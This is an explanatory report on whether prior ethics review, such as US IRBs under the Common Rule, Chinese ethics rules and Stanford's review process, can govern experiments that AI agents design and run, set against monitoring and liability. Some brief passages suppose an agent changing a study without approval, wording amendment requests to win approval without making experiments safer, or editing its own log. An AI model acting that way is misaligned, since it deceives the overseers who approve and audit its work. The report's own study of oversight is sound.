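# Can prior ethics review govern experiments that AI agents design and run?

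## How ethics review works and which AI-run experiments it covers

An ethics board is a committee that must approve research before it starts. A researcher writes a protocol, a plan of what the study will do, to whom and with what safeguards, and the board approves it, asks for changes or rejects it. Many countries have such boards for research on people. The United States calls them institutional review boards (IRBs), and a federal regulation, the Common Rule, governs their membership, what they must check and what happens when a researcher wants to change the plan.

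Prior ethics review is designed for experiments that someone can plan in writing beforehand. This is harder to do with AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and take a series of actions with tools, with little human direction between steps. Agents can now propose an experiment, run it, read the result and start the next one within hours, while a review board may take weeks to answer. One response is to keep requiring approval for each study. Another is to replace prior approval with monitoring and legal liability. A board could also approve limits within which an agent may vary its experiments, or software could do the reviewing. How much any of these options would change depends on what the rules already require and whom they apply to.

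### From Tuskegee to the Common Rule

From 1932 to 1972 the US Public Health Service followed several hundred Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, and withheld treatment so that its doctors could observe the disease. When the press exposed the study, Congress responded by passing the National Research Act of 1974, which made review boards a condition of federal funding for research on people and created a national commission to identify ethical principles for that research. The commission's Belmont Report (1979) set out the three principles of respect for persons, beneficence and justice.

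Regulators who turned the principles into rules had to choose which research to cover, and their choice still matters. The proposal from HEW (1979), the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, would have required review even of some research that the department did not fund. The final rule from its successor, the Department of Health and Human Services, HHS (1981), required review only for research that the department funded, and exempted most studies that consist of surveys, interviews or the observation of public behavior. It also allowed a quicker procedure for minor changes to approved research.

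In 1991 fifteen other departments and agencies adopted the core of the HHS regulations through a Federal Register notice, *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (1991), which took effect that August. The text stayed almost unchanged until a large revision in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026). Institutions have had to comply with the revised version since January 2019.

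### What counts as research on people

The Common Rule applies to research involving human subjects that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. The current text, published online in the eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, defines research as a systematic investigation, including development, testing and evaluation, "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge." The same procedure can therefore count as research or not, depending on its purpose. The regulation also explicitly excludes some activities, including journalism, oral history, public health surveillance and authorized defense or intelligence operations.

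A human subject is a living person about whom an investigator obtains information or biological specimens through intervention or interaction, and then uses them. A living person is also a human subject if the investigator obtains, uses, studies, analyzes or generates private information or specimens that can readily be linked to that person. Intervention includes manipulating a person's environment for research, so an AI agent intervenes when it changes what a volunteer sees on a screen and records what the volunteer does next.

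The word "generates" is especially important for agents. The Common Rule does not cover medical records with the names removed, but if an agent joins those records to a second dataset and works out who one of the patients is, it has generated identifiable private information. A project that began as data analysis has then become research on a person, perhaps without anybody in the laboratory noticing. The Congressional Research Service notes that AI is making re-identification easier. The 2017 revision of the Common Rule requires regulators to reexamine what counts as identifiable at least every four years.

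Research poses minimal risk when the harm or discomfort researchers anticipate is no more likely or severe than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations.

### Exempt, expedited and full review

Many low-risk studies are exempt from most of the Common Rule. Two of the eight exempt categories cover much of what an agent could do online. One covers surveys, interviews, educational tests and the observation of public behavior. The other covers "benign behavioral interventions" with adults who agree to them in advance. These interventions must be brief, harmless, painless, and unlikely to do lasting harm or to offend. The regulation's examples are playing an online game, solving puzzles under various noise conditions, and dividing a sum of cash between oneself and someone else.

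Both categories require either that the records not readily reveal who the participants are, or that disclosing their answers not reasonably threaten their legal position, finances, job prospects, education or reputation. If neither condition is met, an IRB must at least conduct a limited review of the privacy safeguards. A study that deceives participants doesn't qualify for the behavioral exemption unless they agreed beforehand to be misled.

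Expedited review covers types of research that are on a list HHS publishes and involve no more than minimal risk, as well as minor changes to research that a board has already approved. The board's chair, or one or more experienced members the chair picks, can do the review without a meeting. They can approve a study or require changes, but only the full board can reject it.

Everything else goes to a convened meeting. An IRB has at least five members, including one mainly concerned with science, one mainly concerned with nonscientific areas, and one with no other tie to the institution. A majority of members must attend, and a majority of those present must vote to approve the research. The board can get advice from outside experts, for example if its members know little about AI agents, but those experts cannot vote.

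To approve a study, by either route, reviewers must find that:

- the design minimizes risks to participants, and the remaining risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and knowledge;
- the selection of participants is equitable, with extra safeguards for people vulnerable to coercion or undue influence, such as children and prisoners;
- researchers will seek and document informed consent, unless the board waives it;
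- where appropriate, the plan provides for monitoring the data for safety and for protecting privacy.

Each of these is a judgment about a particular design, so a board cannot weigh the risks of the ninth experiment in a series if the agent will design it only after seeing the results of the eighth.

### The amendment rule

The provision that constrains agents most is 45 CFR 46.108(a)(3)(iii). It requires every IRB to have and follow written procedures to ensure that investigators promptly report proposed changes in a research activity and keep to the terms of the approval until the IRB has reviewed and approved those changes. The only exception is for changes "necessary to eliminate apparent immediate hazards to the subject."

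Changes of any size need approval, whether researchers reword a question or double a dose, though a minor change can go to a single reviewer. The regulation does not define "minor." The exception for hazards is narrow. If participants in a sleep study start to faint, the researchers can shorten the sessions at once and deal with the board afterwards. But they have to wait for approval if the data merely suggest that shorter sessions would be somewhat gentler, even though the change would lower the risk.

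In a hypothetical example, a university laboratory with a federal grant uses an agent to find out which written explanations help patients remember how to take a medicine. The study is not exempt, because the laboratory links names to diagnoses. The board has approved testing two explanations on 200 adults. The agent runs the comparison and finds that the shorter text worked better, mostly among older patients. It then drafts an even shorter text, restricts recruitment to people over 65 and adds a question about memory problems.

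All of these are changes in a research activity. The new text alters what participants experience, the age limit bears on equitable selection, and the memory question adds sensitive data. The second experiment cannot lawfully start until a reviewer has approved these changes. A human team might amend a protocol a few times during a project, but this kind of agent normally redesigns the study after each experiment, based on what it learned, so the amendment rule applies at every iteration.

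An agent that runs twenty iterations of six hours each finishes in five days. If a reviewer needs one week for each of the nineteen redesigns in between, the same series takes 138 days, and the agent is idle for 133 of them.

The rule allows some flexibility, because only departures from what the board approved count as changes. If the protocol describes a range of texts and a range of ages, an agent that moves within those ranges is following the protocol. The regulation does not specify how wide the ranges may be, but the board knows less about what it is approving when they are wider.

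The amendment rule does not apply to exempt studies, so an agent can vary a harmless online puzzle as often as it likes. But it could end the exemption with a single change, such as adding a misleading cover story, recruiting sixteen-year-olds, or storing names next to answers about drug use. In its guidance, HHS tells investigators to consult their institution whenever a planned change might end the exemption, and recommends that institutions designate who decides. A person or a piece of software has to recognize such a change before the agent makes it.

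Amendments also matter because boards now have fewer other occasions to look at a study again. Research reviewed by the full board is generally reviewed again at least once a year. Since the 2017 revision, research eligible for expedited review no longer needs this continuing review unless the IRB decides otherwise. For a minimal-risk study, proposed changes and reports of unexpected problems may be all the board hears after approval. Boards can also observe the research, send a third party to do so, or suspend a study that departs from their requirements. They must have a procedure for deciding which projects need outside verification that nothing material has changed. An agent's activity log would be an obvious record to check for this.

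### Which board reviews which experiment

Everything above concerns research on people. Agents also run experiments on animals, experiments on biological material and experiments that use only computers, and the requirements differ greatly between these types of research.

| Experiment | US reviewing body | If the design changes | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| On people | IRB, if federal money supports the work or FDA rules apply | Approval first, except to remove an apparent immediate hazard | Private work outside FDA rules; most product testing |
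| On animals | Institutional animal care and use committee | Approval first for significant changes | Laboratory-bred mice, rats and birds, where no funder's policy applies |
| With engineered genetic material | Institutional biosafety committee, at institutions with NIH funding for such work | Depends on the risk of the new experiment | Private laboratories without NIH funding |
| On computers alone | None | No approval needed | Covered only if the work uses identifiable private information |

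Unlike the human rules, the animal rules set a threshold for which changes need review. A committee must approve significant changes in advance, but an agent can make trivial adjustments between iterations without approval. The biosafety rules are graded by risk, and researchers can begin some lower-risk experiments as soon as they notify the committee. The biosafety rules may change, since COGR (2025), an association of research institutions, listed a new biosafety initiative at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) among the developments its members should follow. Work on anonymous human cells usually needs no IRB review, because a specimen without identifiers is not a human subject. An agent could therefore direct a robotic laboratory to test compounds on such cells continuously without review by any ethics board, unless the work involves engineered genetic material.

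Computer-only experiments have no ethics board because they have no subjects to protect. An agent can train a hundred small language models overnight, or simulate a market, and no federal rule requires anyone to approve the protocol. When such work is dangerous, the danger usually comes from its results, such as a faster way to find flaws in other people's software. IRBs are poorly suited to reviewing that risk even when they have jurisdiction, because the Common Rule instructs them not to consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research."

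The line between experiments on computers and experiments on people is less clear than it looks in the table. An agent that posts messages on a forum to see which ones change readers' minds is experimenting on people, even though the laboratory runs only software.

### Private research, product tests and the missing investigator

Whether an IRB must review a study on people depends largely on who pays for it. However, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has its own regulations for clinical studies of the drugs, devices and other products it oversees, including privately funded trials. A company that uses its own money and tests no FDA-regulated product has no general federal duty to consult an IRB. Many universities review all their research on people as a matter of policy, and states can add their own requirements. Maryland, for example, applies the federal standards to research on people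 regardless of who funds it.

FDA's regulations do not fully match the Common Rule. FDA proposed changes in 2022 to bring them closer, but it had not finished making them by April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. In *HHS Operation TrialBlazer and the Future of US Clinical Trial Access*, the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) described other FDA reforms affecting human-subject protections as part of a wider HHS program on clinical trials.

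Product testing falls outside the Common Rule for a further reason. Suppose a retailer has an agent test several versions of its checkout page, each on ten thousand customers. No federal agency pays for the tests, and the retailer can argue that it wants to know only what works in its own shop, which is not generalizable knowledge. An economist with a federal grant who ran the same tests on the same customers to publish a finding about consumer behavior would have to go through an IRB, even though the customers' exposure would be identical. Companies develop agents and have many users to test on, so a substantial share of agent-run experiments on people may well take place where there is no approval to amend.

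The Common Rule places duties on investigators and institutions, and none of its provisions treats an AI agent as an investigator. Guidance that HHS had online in 2012 interpreted "investigator" as any individual involved in conducting the research, with examples ranging from physicians and nurses to teachers and students. Software is not an individual in that sense, so the natural reading is that the people who start the agent remain the investigators and are responsible for what it does, much as they would be for any other instrument.

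That settles responsibility reasonably well but gives less guidance on how to handle amendments. Investigators must report *proposed* changes, which presupposes some time between proposing a change and making it. An agent can think of a new question overnight and send it to participants within a minute, and the laboratory may first learn of the change from a log file. Since investigators have to keep to the approved terms, they presumably have to make the agent stop before it changes the study. No provision states this requirement or explains how a board should judge whether a particular agent will reliably stop.

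### US oversight in late 2026

The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the part of HHS that interprets the Common Rule and receives reports of incidents, would be the natural source of an answer, but it has lost much of its leadership. Defino (2025) reported in *Klote's Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to 'Fix' OHRP, the Common Rule* that HHS dismissed the office's director, Molly Klote, in July 2025, six months after she took the post. The deputy director and a division director took early retirement. Klote doubted that the remaining staff could attend to anything new.

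Federal agencies can waive parts of the Common Rule if the alternative is consistent with the Belmont principles. In one of the abandoned plans, Klote wanted to use this power to test provisions of the rule in randomized trials and then write regulations based on the results. A federal agency could in principle use the same approach to test a different amendment procedure for studies run by AI agents.

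The office still functions. In spring 2026 it released a shorter version of the form on which institutions promise to comply with the rule, and HHS newsletters from those months give practical advice on training and incident reports. But even before the cuts, Congress's audit office had found that federal agencies inspect few boards. Outside advice has also become scarcer. On March 31, 2025, HHS terminated the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), which made expert recommendations on how to protect research subjects.

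HHS plans to rewrite the Common Rule (RIN 0937-AA16). The *2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda Summary* (July 2026), from the Association of Public and Land-grant Universities (APLU), gives the project's title as "Human Research Protections: Exemptions and Clarifying Provisions Related to Institutional Review Board Oversight." The summary puts it at the proposed rule stage, which means only that a proposal is the next step.

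HHS does not appear to have published that proposal by the end of November 2026, and the existing text remains in force. The journalist Allison Gill (2026), in *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects*, described the proposal in September as still in preparation. In late October it was also missing from the *Executive Order Review Search Results*, the White House's list of rules under review, where significant proposals normally appear before publication. Undated web pages still present an earlier proposal as new, but the archive in HHS's *Requests for Comments* confirms that it dates from September 2015. That proposal led to the 2017 revision.

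HHS has disclosed little about the content. In its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026*, HHS says it is "considering" revisions that would expand the exemptions for some low-risk research and allow flexibility in the review of "de minimis protocol changes." Gill objects to the whole plan, especially its aim of redefining "undue influence," which Gill expects to weaken protection for vulnerable people.

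The phrase about de minimis changes is the most important one for agents. If trivial amendments no longer needed prior review, an agent could make small adjustments between iterations without stopping. Twenty such adjustments can add up to a study that the board never saw. To catch that drift, the agency's test would need to compare each version with the original protocol rather than the previous version.

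## The case for approving each study before it starts

Defenders of prior approval would keep the rule that amendments need approval when agents run the research, even though it can leave an agent idle for most of a project. Their position is older than the Common Rule. The World Medical Association adopted the Declaration of Helsinki, its statement of ethics for medical research, in 1964. Jordan (2019), in *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee*, quotes the 2013 edition, which requires a committee's approval before a study begins and forbids any amendment "without consideration and approval by the committee." The same article of the Declaration gives the committee the right to monitor ongoing studies. Supporters of prior approval therefore accept monitoring, but they deny that it can replace approval beforehand.

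### Harm that cannot be undone

Review before a study starts can prevent a permanent injury, while a committee that learns of the injury from a log file can only prevent the next one. The Nuremberg Code, which followed the trial of Nazi doctors, also calls the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential." Consent has to come before the experiment, because people who may forgive it afterward have already lost the chance to refuse.

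Prior review applies even when researchers plan to mislead participants and explain the deception later. Under the Common Rule, the board decides before anyone takes part whether researchers may withhold information.

Prior review matters more for agents because they can reach many people before anyone checks their work. Suppose the laboratory that tests explanations of how to take a medicine starts its agent at six on Friday evening and reads the log at nine on Monday morning. At six hours per experiment, the agent has completed ten, with 200 adults in each. If it wrote a sentence for the second experiment that wrongly suggests doubling a missed dose, and kept that sentence in the later texts, up to 1,800 people could have read it. A human team that runs one such experiment a month would have reached 200 people before its next meeting.

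This is the only argument for prior approval that depends directly on timing. It is strong wherever a mistake could injure someone, but much weaker for mistakes like a confusing survey question. It also doesn't settle whether the board has to approve each experiment in advance or the worst thing the agent is able to do.

### Why investigators should not judge their own studies

In 1966 Henry Beecher, an anesthesiologist at Harvard, published an article describing 22 medical studies that he considered unethical. As Jordan summarizes it, the researchers put people at undue risk, usually without telling them, and some ignored signs in their own results that the research was injuring its subjects. Beecher nevertheless placed more trust in an "intelligent, informed, conscientious, compassionate, responsible" investigator than in committees.

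The national commission's Belmont Report calls for review of any activity that contains an element of research. Its 1978 companion report on institutional review boards starts from the premise that investigators should not be the only judges of their own studies, because they want to gain knowledge as well as protect their subjects.

Jesse Gelsinger's death in a gene therapy trial in 1999 is a well-known later example. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a science policy think tank, recounts that the lead investigator held a large financial interest in a company that stood to gain from the trial. The university had waived parts of its conflict-of-interest policy, and most of the people overseeing the work were its own faculty, so the oversight was not very independent.

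An agent judges its designs by the goal somebody set for it, even though it owns no shares and has no career to advance. If the goal is to maximize how much patients remember of a text, the agent will not count how many of them the text frightened unless someone thought to measure fear. Nobody can yet rely on an agent's conscience, so Beecher's remedy is not available either. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values*, Resnik, Hosseini and Hauswald (2026) consider building ethical rules into AI systems and training them on morally sound data. They expect both methods to fail in some situations that the developers did not foresee, and conclude that human scientists must "carefully review and vet" the questions and results that AI systems generate.

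They give that job to the scientists who run the project, though, whose judgment Beecher's cases call into question. An ethics board is better placed to be impartial. But an outside committee that read the agent's results every evening would be just as impartial as one that approved the plan, so this argument supports independent review without showing that it has to happen before the study starts.

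### What the prospect of review changes

Researchers who know that a board will read their plan may remove the parts it might object to before submitting it. If many do, the number of studies that boards reject or alter understates what boards achieve. This is hard to test, because a plan that someone drops before submission leaves no record.

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) requires applicants for certain AI grants to describe how their work might harm society. Stanford HAI (2024), the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI, describes a team that planned an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. While working through the examples on the form, the researchers realized that someone could use the tool to find poisons. Before the reviewers commented, the team promised to publicize the tool's proper uses and monitor how people used it. The reviewers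 then asked for stronger measures.

When an agent designs experiments, this effect reaches the people who write the first protocol but not necessarily the experiments the agent designs later on its own. A laboratory could restore some of the effect by making the agent draft an amendment request that describes the risks of each redesign. The agent might then choose safer designs, but it might also get better at finding wording that boards approve, without making the experiments any safer.

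### The responsibility gap

An approved protocol has a named investigator, so an injured participant or a regulator who wants an explanation knows whom to contact. This matters more when software makes some of the decisions. Hosseini, Murad and Resnik (2026) describe a "responsibility gap" in *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research*, an essay in the Hastings Center Report. They argue that machines cannot be accountable because they lack moral agency, and that the researchers supervising them may not be fully responsible if they had too little training, did not know the system's limits or could not have checked its results. Nobody is then fully responsible for the error. The essay compares these researchers to drivers who crashed while relying on a Tesla's driving assistance.

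Resnik, Hosseini and Hauswald describe a hypothetical AI system that studies how much weight a roof can carry and leaves out heavy snow. The roof collapses and kills 50 people. They worry that researchers will excuse such outcomes by saying "the system made that call," but they think the problem is manageable if institutions define in advance who oversees what. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that each team might name an "AI guarantor" who answers for the AI-assisted part of the work.

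Close supervision slows an agent down, and some of these writers accept that. In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026) answer the objection that human checks defeat the purpose of an autonomous system. They argue that scientists should not give up accountability in order to work faster, and advise them to supervise an agent as they would a graduate student who is bound to make mistakes. In the newspaper commentary *Does science need autonomous AI?*, Hosseini (2026) goes further and asks whether science needs such tools at all, since they may do more harm than slower research led by people.

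None of them calls for an ethics board to approve every iteration, but their premises can lead to that requirement. Someone has to be able to answer for each experiment, and the agent can't. A person can properly answer only for an experiment they understood before it ran. Understanding takes time, so the agent has to wait while someone reads its plan. On this view the delay is useful because it is the only point at which a responsible person can still reject the experiment.

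The weak step in this argument is the claim that people can answer only for what they understood beforehand. A dog's owner is responsible for a bite even without having foreseen it. *Ethics Review of AI research* (Kerasidou, Melham and colleagues, 2025) describes an Oxford workshop on ethics review where some participants took a similar view, that researchers could reasonably be accountable for the uncertainty of using AI from the moment they decide to use it. If that is right, researchers are accountable without a pause for approval. *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, Ai2's November 2026 account of interviews with 17 scientists, also starts from the position that scientists who delegate a task remain responsible for how the work is done.

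A pause also helps only if someone uses it to understand the experiment better. When each redesign waits a week for an answer, the request probably spends most of that week in a queue. Approval can even blur responsibility, because a laboratory can point to the board that approved the study. IFP would make the reviewing board responsible for the ethical judgment and the institution responsible for how researchers carry out the study. An agent that redesigns its own study does not fall clearly under either responsibility.

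### Extending prior review to AI research

Because existing boards miss much AI research, several people and governments have tried to build a form of prior review that would cover it.

Jordan's paper, published by the Future of Privacy Forum, was an early attempt to design an AI review committee, which others had called for without designing. Jordan took the institutional biosafety committee as the main model, added features of the boards for human and animal research, and matched the level of review to a project's risk. The model suits AI well in one respect, because biosafety committees consider what an experiment might release into the world. A committee of this type could therefore review the computer-only experiments that no US body currently reviews.

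Stanford has had a working ethics review process since 2020. Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist and one of its founders, traces the idea in Stanford University's *Q&A* to an email from a colleague, Debra Satz, about a failed grant application. Satz had remarked that IRBs look at risks to human subjects but not to human society. The founders tied their review to grants because, as they put it in *ESR* (2021), "funding is a rare moment of institutional leverage." Most AI research at Stanford never went to an IRB, but nearly all researchers needed funding.

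The funding program first judges proposals on merit and passes those it favors to the ESR. Applicants have already written a statement of what could go wrong, who might be harmed and what they will do about it. A panel from several disciplines comments, asks questions and may propose further safeguards. The program cannot release the money until this review is complete. In rare cases the panel may recommend against funding.

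By November 2024 the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers, worth more than $67 million, according to Stanford HAI. The risk of bias came up in 80% of the institute's projects and deliberate misuse in 61%. When the founders surveyed researchers after the first year, 58% felt the process had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. These answers are encouraging but self-reported, and the people who run the process collected them. The review continues in Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants*, a call for proposals due in August 2026, which requires a one-page statement that should make teams "stop and think."

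But they only have to do so once, before a grant that lasts a year. An agent could redesign its experiments hundreds of times in that year without sending anything back to the panel. Stanford's process is good evidence that review can cover computer-only research and change some plans, but it provides little evidence about approving each experiment.

China has made prior review of AI research a legal requirement. Ten government and Party-linked bodies issued general rules in 2023. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated them as *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025). The rules apply to companies as well as universities and hospitals, and they cover research without human or animal subjects if it may raise ethical risks for health, the environment or public order. US boards do not review most company research or most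 research without such subjects.

A Chinese ethics committee has at least seven members, and two-thirds of those present must agree on a decision. It should generally decide within 30 days of accepting an application. Some projects then need a second approval from a panel of outside experts. These projects include AI models that can sway public opinion and systems that make decisions largely on their own where lives are at risk. An agent that chose drug doses for volunteers might well be such a system.

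The Chinese rules treat changes differently from the Common Rule. The person in charge must promptly report any adjustment that may have altered the ethical risks. The committee then assesses it, advises whether to continue or suspend the work, and conducts a new review if necessary. At least two members can review minor modifications that do not change the balance of risk and benefit. An agent that shortens a text could perhaps keep running under these rules, whereas a US board would have to approve the new text first. But someone has to notice when a small change has made the study riskier, and there may be no one to do so if the agent works overnight.

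In April 2026, ten departments again issued trial rules, this time specifically for AI. According to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026), reviewers should focus on areas including human well-being, fairness, controllability and trustworthiness, and examine details such as the choice of training data. Zhu (2026) reports in *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines* that the measures single out, among other activities, systems that merge humans and machines and strongly affect behavior, mental state or health.

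An earlier draft describes the procedure in more detail, though the final text may differ. The draft would require organizations that create AI systems to set up an ethics committee or hire an outside one, according to CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*. Digital Watch's *China AI ethics draft translated by Georgetown's CSET* reports that committees would generally review approved work again within 12 months, or within six if it had needed the expert panel, and would normally finish an emergency review within 72 hours.

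### Whether boards could be fast enough

The obvious objection to prior approval is that it is slow, and many of its supporters agree. The Oxford participants thought that existing ethics governance was a good basis for AI research but might be too slow when AI methods change during a project. They suggested rapid reviews, periodic reviews and a list of AI experts that committees could consult. Some also warned committees against treating a project more strictly just because it uses AI.

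IFP thinks that boards are slow largely because researchers cannot choose a different one. Its worst example is a study of a rare disease that used only samples already in a biobank and took two and a half years to approve. The university steered the investigators to a staff member who wrote applications for them, and the first draft alone took six months. When IFP later described the study, without names, to an independent board, the board thought the study would almost certainly have been exempt and estimated that the process would take about seven days, with a fee of $1,105.

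Federal rules already let a university rely on an outside board, and the National Institutes of Health has required a single board for the multisite studies it funds since 2018. The INVESTED trial, which compared two flu vaccines in patients with high-risk heart disease, was a pilot for this arrangement. IFP reports that sites that handed over their review got approval in 81 days on average, compared with 121 days for sites that did not. The sites that handed over their review also reported higher initial costs and more administrative work, and some still did parts of their own review.

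IFP wants to give federally funded researchers the right to choose any qualified board. It also wants to stop universities from paying for their boards out of general overhead, so that researchers can see the price. Boards might then compete by being lenient, especially since they differ in what they will approve. IFP replies that independent boards face the same federal rules, have fewer ties to the investigators and already review many industry trials. It also calls for accreditation and more spot checks. Without those measures, the reply is not very reassuring, because federal agencies inspect few boards and OHRP has lost many staff.

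The proposal is worded more confidently than the evidence on speed justifies. Review by the full board takes longest, but IFP found few studies that measured how long university and hospital boards take. To compare times by level of review, it set figures from one Veterans Affairs medical center between 2009 and 2011 against those from a single independent board. Times varied greatly even within the medical center, and the center and the independent board may have reviewed quite different studies.

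Even if all the promised improvements arrived, they would mostly help people who are waiting to begin. The table below shows how long the earlier series of 20 six-hour iterations would take if a reviewer had to approve every redesign. Most of the review times are for initial reviews, and amendments may be quicker.

| Time to review each redesign | Length of the series | Time the agent is idle |
|---|---|---|
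| 30 days (China's general limit) | 575 days | 99% |
| 7 days (the independent board's estimate for the biobank study) | 138 days | 96% |
| 72 hours (emergency limit in China's draft AI rules) | 62 days | 92% |
| 24 hours | 24 days | 79% |
| About 6 hours | 10 days | 50% |

To keep the agent busy even half the time, a reviewer would have to answer within about six hours, including nights and weekends. No reform of the kind IFP proposes would make review nearly that fast. Anyone who wants a person to approve every redesign therefore has to justify the delay. That is easier when a badly worded text could lead a patient to take a double dose than when the agent is only changing the order of the questions.

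## The case for monitoring and liability in place of prior approval

Some critics think ethics boards delay all research, and an agent that sits idle for a week after every experiment is an extreme case of that delay. These critics would let studies start without permission and punish researchers who do harm. Carl Schneider, a professor of law and internal medicine at the University of Michigan, argued in his book *The Censor's Hand* (2015) that boards should not exist.

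In an interview with Inside Higher Ed, Schneider compares researchers with doctors. Doctors, Schneider argues, often use treatments that nobody has properly tested, and their misjudgments hurt far more people each year than research has in its modern history. Yet "we do not make doctors get prior approval for every treatment." Disciplinary bodies, criminal courts and private lawsuits deal with bad doctors afterward, and Schneider would treat researchers the same way. In *Research Censorship on Campus*, a review of the book, the health lawyer George Annas (2015) highlights Schneider's term for the present system, "event licensing," which means that researchers need new permission for each study.

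The comparison omits licensing. Doctors need no permission for each treatment partly because they must hold a license to practice, which they can lose. An agent has no license or career to lose, so any punishment has to fall on the people or companies that run it.

### Abolishing boards or narrowing their work

Schneider also objects to the boards' incentives, because a board may be blamed for approving a study that goes wrong but suffers little for refusing one. The law professor David Hyman makes the same point in *The Pathologies of Institutional Review Boards* (2007) with an example from drug regulation. In his account, a team at the FDA was ready to recommend approval of a new form of insulin after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. The team's supervisor agreed that the drug was safe and effective but refused to sign, because a quick approval would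 look bad if anything went wrong. A board that has never seen an AI agent run a study would have at least as much reason to be cautious.

Hyman nevertheless wants to keep boards for riskier work. Hyman would exempt surveys, interviews and the observation of public behavior if the participants were adults able to decide for themselves, without requiring a board to confirm the exemption. Hyman expects that institutions free to design their own oversight would have combined advance review with later enforcement in proportions that varied with the risk and the researcher's record. Annas also rejects abolishing boards, but would likewise exclude surveys and interviews with adults from review. Annas would also turn OHRP into an independent agency that hears appeals against boards' decisions and publishes its reasons.

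The planned HHS revision of the Common Rule is closer to narrowing it than to abolishing it. In a Hebrew-language article on the plan, Avi Blizovsky (2026) reports that the department concedes that some studies would get less oversight and that institutions might apply the changes differently.

Under Hyman's proposal, an agent could reword a questionnaire for adults a hundred times without asking anyone, but the laboratory that tests explanations of how to take a medicine would still need a board's approval, because it changes what patients read and then measures the effect. Under Schneider's proposal, the laboratory wouldn't need approval either.

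Little data supports either position. Silberman and Kahn (2011), in *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards*, gathered 52 studies of the burdens of review. They concluded that the burden is real, but that the evidence is too limited to estimate its size or guide reform. They made an exception for research at several sites, where review by several local boards is likely to be burdensome.

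Schneider and Hyman were writing about human researchers, but their position has a further argument when AI agents design the experiments. A board has to predict harm from a plan that cannot describe the agent's later experiments. Monitors observe what happens to participants, so they don't need to know the next design in advance.

### How monitoring would work

Clinical trials already use most of the methods that monitoring would need. Before the first participant enrolls, the investigators write down what result would make them stop. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* explains that trials must do this, and that they usually fix the number and timing of the interim analyses as well. Repeated looks at the data make false alarms more likely. If a treatment has no effect and the investigators test it five times during the trial at the usual 5% level, they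 have about a 14% chance of at least one "significant" result. A rule written in advance also keeps them from finding reasons to continue after they have seen the data.

The protocol *DOuble SEquential External Defibrillation for Refractory Ventricular Fibrillation (DOSE VF)* describes a trial of three ways to give shocks to people in a type of cardiac arrest that is hard to reverse. After 450 patients had enrolled, a monitoring board would compare survival and consider stopping the trial for harm if the one-sided *p* value was below 0.0005. If the methods were equally safe, a difference that large would occur by chance less than once in 2,000 such comparisons.

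This threshold is hard to meet. Suppose the three groups had 150 patients each and 22 survived in the standard group. By a simple test, the result would cross the threshold only if about five or fewer survived in another group. The protocol also provides for constant monitoring of adverse events, which the board would consider.

Such a board is a data monitoring committee, a group that watches a running study's results and can recommend stopping it. FDA's draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) notes that the committee is often the only group that can see which treatment is doing better during the trial. The sponsor appoints the members, who should be independent of it. FDA's regulations require a committee only for certain emergency trials without full consent, but the draft strongly recommends one wherever participants risk death or serious illness.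 The committee only advises, and in the defibrillation trial the principal investigator has the final say on stopping. An IRB, by contrast, can refuse or suspend a study.

Incident reports cover what happens between the committee's meetings. In *Effectiveness and acceptability of two insertable device models for non-surgical management*, the protocol for a trial of devices for women with obstetric fistula, staff watch continuously for serious adverse events and report them to the monitoring board and the IRBs. The study's doctors can also withdraw a woman from the trial if a device harms her. If an agent runs the study, participants need some way to reach a person, because an agent told to measure recall may not treat a participant's report of feeling ill as a result.

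The agent's log can record every version of a message, who saw it and when. Auditors could compare a sample of entries with the messages participants received. This works only if the log is stored where the agent cannot edit it.

The last step is to compensate people who are injured. For research above minimal risk, the Common Rule requires investigators to tell participants whether compensation is available for injuries, but it does not require them to offer any. A system that relied on monitoring could make whoever runs the agent pay for injuries even if no one proves negligence.

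FDA says in its draft that a monitoring committee may be "impractical and of little value" when a trial enrolls people quickly and follows them only briefly, as an experiment lasting six hours would. For short trials that still need a committee, FDA suggests pausing before each increase in dose or using an independent monitor who can act faster. Pausing before a higher dose is a limited form of prior approval, so even a system built on monitoring may bring some of it back when the risks are high.

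### Automatic halts in company testing

Technology companies have automated part of this work. They run A/B tests, which show different versions of a product to randomly chosen users, and they run too many for people to watch each one. In a description of its Experimentation Platform, Microsoft advises teams to set alerts on "guardrail" metrics such as page load time and error rates. The software notifies the team if a metric moves a long way or its *p* value falls below a threshold. Microsoft also has an alert for a mismatch between the planned and actual split of users. If a test should divide users equally but one group is significantly smaller, something has gone wrong. For example, one version may be crashing before it records the visit.

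Some platforms can also stop the test. Optimizely, which sells testing software, explains how in its help page *Guardrail alerts*. A customer chooses a metric, sets a threshold and turns on automatic pausing, which is off by default. Optimizely then checks the metric every six hours for the first two weeks and less often after that. If a check finds that the metric has crossed the threshold, Optimizely sends an alert and pauses the experiment, so users stop seeing the harmful version.

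This is much faster than a committee and is the best available model for supervising an agent, but the schedule suits tests that last for weeks. An agent could finish a six-hour experiment between two checks. A laboratory could check after every participant instead, but more checks mean more false alarms. Even with one check per experiment at the 5% level, a series of 20 harmless experiments has a 64% chance of at least one needless halt. A stricter threshold would prevent most of these halts but would delay the response to real harm.

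### What it means when nobody has been hurt

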